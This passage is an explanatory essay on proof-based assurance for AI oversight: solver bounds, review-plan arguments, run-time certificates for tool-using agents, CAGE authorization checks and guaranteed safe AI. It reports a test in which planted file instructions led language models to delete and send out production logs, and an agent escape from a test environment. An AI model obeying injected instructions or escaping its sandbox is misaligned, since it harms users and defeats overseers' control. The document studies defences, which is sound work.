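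For each new random solution, the method calculates how far its cost is from the nearest cost in part of the first sample. It reports the largest difference as an upper bound on the gap. The bound is valid if at least one new solution has a difference at least as large as the true gap. If a share $p$ of all solutions have such a difference, the chance of drawing at least one in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$.

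The value of $p$ is usually unknown because it depends on the unknown optimum. Akella and Ames could calculate it for a travelling salesman problem with ten stops, where it was 0.108. A second sample of 61 routes was then enough for 99.9% confidence, and the limit held in about 99.9% of 2,000 trials. For six standard test functions, they assumed that $p$ was at least 0.01 and used 300 samples, which should give 95% confidence. The limit held in all 5,000 trials on each function. But if $p$ had been 0.001, the actual confidence would have been 26%, and the user could not have told this from the result.

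A controller that solves a similar problem many times a second has no time to draw a second sample at each step, so Akella and Ames measured the gap in 459 random environments for a robot choosing its next waypoint. If new environments come from the same distribution, then with 99% confidence, at least 99% of them have a gap no larger than the largest one measured. With 300 samples per decision, the largest measured gap was about 3 centimetres.

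This gap is relevant to safety because the cost of a waypoint jumps to 100 if the robot would come too close to an obstacle or another robot within the next five time steps. A waypoint within 3 centimetres of a safe optimum therefore avoids such a conflict in the model. However, Akella and Ames measured the gaps against the best solution found by a local search that started from the best of 2,000 random waypoints. If that search missed a better waypoint, the true gaps were larger than recorded.

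## What such bounds can contribute to the oversight of AI systems

An assurance argument consists of a claim about a system in a particular use, premises that together imply the claim, and evidence for the premises. Any premise without evidence is an assumption, and a good argument lists its assumptions. A solver's bound can support a premise about the best achievable value, but not every safety claim needs such a premise.

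### An assurance argument for the review plan

Suppose a developer adopts the plan {B, C} and claims that, after the 50-minute review, the agent's actions will cause at most 80 points of harm that nobody has caught. The plan leaves action A unreviewed, with an estimated harm of 60. The developer might list these premises:

| Premise | Evidence that could support it | Is a solver certificate that evidence? |
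|---|---|---|
| 1. The log contains every action the agent took | Comparison with records that the agent cannot change | No |
| 2. A's true harm is at most 20 points above its estimate | Expert assessment of a random sample of past actions with similar scores | No |
| 3. Reviewing B and C takes at most 50 minutes | The minutes in the log, and timings of past reviews | No |
| 4. The overseer recognizes and prevents any harm from B and C | Trial reviews with planted harmful actions | No |
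| 5. Up to 80 points of uncaught harm is acceptable | A decision by the people responsible, made before the search | No |
| 6. No plan leaves less than 60 points of estimated harm unreviewed | A checked proof of the bound | Yes |

The first four premises imply the claim, and the fifth makes it a claim about safety. The second premise is probably the weakest, because a sample can show how large scoring errors usually are but can't rule out a rare large one.

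The argument doesn't depend on premise 6. If some other plan left only 10 points unreviewed, {B, C} would still meet the threshold. The developer needs premise 6 to show that the overseer made the best possible use of the 50 minutes. Whether a better plan was available can matter, for example, under British health and safety law, which requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

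### Planning review time and choosing a monitor

A bound can also show that the overseer has too little time. The earlier argument with prices covers every time limit at once: at a price of 4 points per minute, no plan that takes $m$ minutes can cover more than $4m + 40$ points. If the threshold for unreviewed harm is 50, the overseer has to cover at least 230 of the 280 points, which takes at least 47.5 minutes. A manager who can offer only 45 minutes therefore knows that no schedule will meet the threshold, and can find another reviewer or give the agent less to do. A full search shows that the exact time needed is 60 minutes, because only a review of all three actions covers at least 230 points.

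Exact solvers can also help developers choose a monitor that people can read. A decision tree of depth 3 has at most eight rules, so an auditor can read them all and check, for instance, that the monitor flags every change to access rights.

The proof of optimality can show that trees of this size are not accurate enough. Suppose the solver proves that every tree of depth 3 makes errors on at least 9% of 2,000 past cases, but the developer needs an error rate of at most 5%. Because of the optimizer's curse, the best tree's error rate on past cases tends to understate its true error rate, and here even that rate is above the limit. If a tree had a true error rate of 5% or less, the chance that it would get at least 9% of a random sample of 2,000 cases wrong is below 0.2%, by Hoeffding's inequality. The developer can therefore be confident that no tree of this depth is good enough, and should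 try deeper trees or better measurements instead of a longer search. A heuristic's failure to find a good tree would not support this conclusion, because the heuristic might have missed one.

### Run-time certificates for tool-using agents

A review after the fact comes too late for some actions, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. Two methods from 2026 check a language model agent's tool calls before they run. Tool calls are commands that make other software read a file, send a message or transfer money.

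#### Bounding the risk of a whole task

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) bounds the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm during a task with a limited number of steps. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts to describe the agent's situation, such as whether it can write files and whether it has confirmation for the task. They also list the possible results of each type of tool call in each situation. A filter then permits only certain calls in each situation, but it always lets the agent halt and hand over to a human.

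Logs of past tasks supply the probabilities of the listed results, with a margin for sampling error. Let $\bar V_k(s)$ be the bound on the probability of harm within $k$ more steps from situation $s$. It is 1 if harm has already happened and 0 if the agent has halted or has no steps left. Otherwise,

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a}\; \max_{q}\; \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $a$ ranges over the permitted calls and $q$ over all the probabilities that are compatible with the logs. The calculation therefore assumes that the agent always makes the most dangerous permitted call and that the environment is as dangerous as the logs allow. The bound holds for any language model behind the filter, so a developer can replace the model without computing a new certificate.

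For example, suppose a call has two possible results, one of them harmful, and the harmful one never occurred in 10,000 logged uses. If 20 such estimates from the logs must all hold at once with 95% confidence, the method gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the probability of harm per use, or 17% over ten uses. With a risk budget of 5% per task, the filter would have to forbid the call in at least some situations. An exact binomial calculation would give a bound of only about 0.06% per use, so the method's bounds can be much looser than necessary for rare events.

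The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The chosen facts capture everything in the agent's history that affects the result of its next call.
- The lists of possible results are complete.
- Halting is always possible and safe.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model makes it, and it has not changed since the logs.

The first is hard to support. If the agent's earlier history can shift the probabilities by one percentage point per call, the risk bound for a ten-step task can rise by up to ten points. Baheri and Wei use a statistical test to check for such effects. When they deliberately left out the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven combinations of situation and call that it could examine. But they stress that the test can refute a set of facts but not certify one.

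The first test of the method used a simulated grid whose true probabilities were known. Each of 100 datasets was used to build a new filter, and the true worst-case risk was always below the certified bound. With 12,000 logged episodes per dataset, the average bound was 7.4% and the average true risk 0.8%.

They then built a robust filter for a simulated file system from the logs of 4,000 episodes in which a scripted agent never did anything dangerous. A simpler filter, which treated the logged frequencies as exact, certified a risk of zero and let an adversarial program cause harm every time. The robust filter assumes the worst about any call missing from the logs, so it blocked the dangerous calls, while forbidding only 4.2% of all situation-call combinations.

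Language models then took the scripted agent's place, with 150 episodes each. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them to someone. Here are the results for the scripted agent and three versions of Qwen2.5:

| Controller | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Task completed without filter | Task completed with filter |
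|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

When the filter blocks a call, it prompts the model for another, and it halts the task after four blocks in a row. The 3B model did better with the filter because it then obtained the confirmation it had skipped. The 1.5B model always started with a forbidden call and ended with the task halted.

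Across all seven controllers, none of the 1,050 filtered episodes was unsafe. The certified risk was also 0.00, presumably because none of the permitted calls could lead to harm according to the engineers' lists. If so, the certificate depends more on those lists than on the logs. A risk budget also needs a sensible scale, because a limit of 5% per task would allow an average of 50 harmful tasks in every thousand.

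#### Authorizing a single action

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) deals with slightly wrong information. Suppose a bank's agent wants to approve a transaction with a recorded risk score of 0.46. According to the record, the score comes from a credit check, for which the bank's policy allows up to 0.60. But the true score may be up to 0.10 higher, and it may have come from a sanctions screen, for which the limit is 0.52.

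| What is wrong with the record | Score | Limit | Approval allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| The score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| The source | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

A system that checks for each error separately would approve the transaction. CAGE checks every combination, finds the last row, and refers the decision to a human. Delattre and colleagues prove that any method that never approves an unsafe combination has to abstain in such cases, so better software cannot remove the need for these referrals.

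If the policy consists of simple rules in code, CAGE can certify the decision against the policy itself. Otherwise, it trains a model to imitate the policy, and the certificate covers only the imitation. In a test on card transactions, the version that used the policy itself made no approvals that were unsafe for any combination within the limits, but 8.2% of the approvals from one version that used a trained model were unsafe for at least one. A large language model acting as judge approved 92% of the transactions that looked safe as recorded but were unsafe for some combination.

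On ordinary data, the exact version cleared 57% of the card transactions and 46% of the cases in a second dataset of system measurements, while the trained versions cleared only 2% to 14%. The rest go to human reviewers, whose time must again be allocated.

The certificate also depends on errors staying within certain limits. In the transaction data, scores drifted by more than 0.10 once a record was about ten seconds old. As Delattre and colleagues allowed older records, the share of wrong approvals across the whole system rose from 1.8% to 7.1%. None of these approvals violated the certificate, because it doesn't cover errors that large. CAGE certifies each decision separately, so a series of individually acceptable actions could still add up to harm.

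### The case for proof-based assurance

Some researchers want to extend proofs from individual filters to whole applications of advanced AI. In 2024 a group including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI. Each has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

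*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues for it on several grounds. Testing can't cover every input and every future environment. Developers of AI above some level of risk should have to meet rigorous safety standards, as builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. A proof makes its assumptions explicit, so people who don't trust one another can inspect them and check the result. Developers can reuse a world model and specification for later AI systems, which spreads the cost.

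A proof about a model can apply to the real system even if the model is inexact, as long as the model covers everything the system might do. For example, a model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is imprecise but can still be correct. This is the reply to critics who object that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world.

This is the same idea as a solver's relaxation, and it also works in the review problem. Suppose nobody trusts the harm estimates, but experts can set upper limits of 200 for A, 110 for B and 130 for C. The plan {A, C} then leaves at most 110 points of true harm, while {B, C} could leave up to 200. If the threshold is 130, the overseer can accept {A, C} without knowing any of the true values. The limits can be loose, as long as the true harms don't exceed them. However, very loose limits may rule out every plan, including good ones.

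The co-author also argues that a proof can offer something between absolute certainty and a mere estimate, such as a guarantee that the probability of overheating is at most 1%. If observations depart from the model while the system is running, a monitor can switch to a more cautious backup. The approach suits domains with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because safety in open-ended conversation seems too hard to specify.

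The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency). It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. Its organizers hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme changed course because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

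The programme had set aside £18 million to train specialized AI systems to use its tools, but moved this money into the tools themselves. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director at the time, David Dalrymple, explained that general-purpose models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit that many AI agents can use to produce software and other designs with proofs. It will start with cybersecurity, where earlier projects have shown that verified software can withstand determined attacks.

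The change makes the programme more practical but means its success would show less. A verified firewall could protect a power grid from an AI system without establishing anything about that system's aims. Ammann also expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions. People will still have to examine these, so the programme funds ways to find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

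### Do impossibility results rule this out?

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can always finish in polynomial time, never certify a misaligned system, and never reject an aligned one. Agarwal defines alignment as correct behaviour over an open-ended range of inputs.

Verifying a property of an ordinary neural network is NP-hard. For architectures that can simulate any computation, it is undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited memory and precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

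Suppose a classifier accepts every number between 0 and 1 above some cutoff, and counts as aligned if it accepts at least 95% of the range. It is aligned with a cutoff of 0.04 but not with a cutoff of 0.06. The two versions differ only on numbers between 0.04 and 0.06, so if no test falls in that interval, the tests can't tell them apart. The same problem arises with any finite set of tests.

This second part limits verifiers that only observe outputs. A verifier that can read the classifier's code can look up the cutoff. Similarly, the single input to the monitor in the earlier example could take infinitely many values between −1 and 1, but two cases were enough to prove that the monitor flags all of them.

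The first part concerns a single procedure that must work for every system. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, point out that undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe. A common method is to find a property that holds at the start, survives every step of the program, and rules out harm. The proof then covers every possible run without examining each one.

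Agarwal accepts that certificates are possible for a bounded set of inputs. In an experiment with a small network, a fast verifier proved a property on up to 49% of the target region but was inconclusive on larger parts. The verifier used only crude layer-by-layer bounds, so dividing the region might have let it prove more. Restricting the inputs doesn't remove the worst-case hardness, but many particular cases are manageable. Agarwal considers it harder to ensure that the chosen set covers the inputs the system will receive in use.

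Nobody can fully describe the set of inputs for a language model that can read any text. Run-time methods avoid this difficulty by restricting the agent's actions instead. Whatever the agent reads, it can make only the permitted calls. This can support a claim that the agent won't delete files or make unauthorized payments, but not the broader claim that the model is aligned. None of the certificates described here establishes that a frontier model is aligned.

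#### Where the risk goes after a proof

Kang and Kim also ask what can still go wrong once someone has proved a system safe. They identify four places. Each has a counterpart in the review problem:

| Remaining risk | In the review problem |
|---|---|
| The verifier accepts an invalid proof | The proof checker has a bug |
| The mathematical theory is inconsistent | Ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction |
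| The formal definitions don't express what people mean by safety | Unreviewed harm omits a kind of damage that matters |
| The model doesn't match the deployed system | The log omits an action, or a review takes longer than listed |

Bugs in the verifier are a practical concern. In 2026 Lean's developers fixed several errors that could have let the system, which checks mathematical proofs by computer, accept invalid ones. AI systems had helped find some of these errors. An inconsistency in arithmetic is much less likely than a verifier bug, since mathematicians have relied on arithmetic for so long.

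A mismatch between the system a proof describes and the deployed system is a serious risk because each deployment can introduce a new one. Kang and Kim illustrate this with the isolated test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. Testers had treated one component as a channel for fetching software packages, but the deployed version could do more. A proof based on the testers' description would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

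Kang and Kim reserve "assurance" for what someone has proved, and don't allow for degrees of it. By that standard, Baheri and Wei's certificate provides no assurance of safety, because its probabilities come from logs. But a safety threshold usually permits some risk, so a well-supported bound of 1% can be enough to meet a threshold of 5%.

### What to disclose alongside a gap

Agarwal proposes that every safety claim should state which guarantee it gives up, what the remaining guarantee covers, and what falls outside it. For a solver's gap, this means disclosing at least six things. Suppose someone stops the search in the review problem early, with the plan {A, C} and a proof that no plan covers more than 230 points. The developer could truthfully report a gap of 28%. A fuller report would contain the following:

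| Item | Disclosure for the interrupted search |
|---|---|
| Objective | Estimated harm reviewed, to be maximized: 180 points found, at most 230 possible |
| Data | The period the log covers, who or what scored the actions, and how large the scoring errors were in the latest expert sample |
| Threshold | At most 80 points of estimated harm unreviewed, set before the search; this plan leaves 100 |
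| Tolerances | How far the solver may violate a constraint, in minutes; the largest violation in this plan; the gap at which the solver reports "optimal" |
| Checker | Its name and version, the exact file it checked, and whether it accepted the bound, rejected it or ran out of time |
| Unproved steps | The harm scoring, the translation of the review rules into a formulation, and any simplification before the search that the proof leaves out |

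A reader can tell from the threshold row, but not from the 28% figure, that the plan fails. An acceptable plan may still exist, because the proven bound rules out only plans that would leave less than 50 points. The report should therefore also state whether the overseer continued the search, extended the review or paused the agent.

A certificate for a tool-using agent also needs to include the number of steps it covers, the permitted risk per task, the expected number of tasks, the confidence level, and the maximum age of the records the agent relies on. The developer should also report how many decisions the filter refers to humans each day and how many they have time to review.
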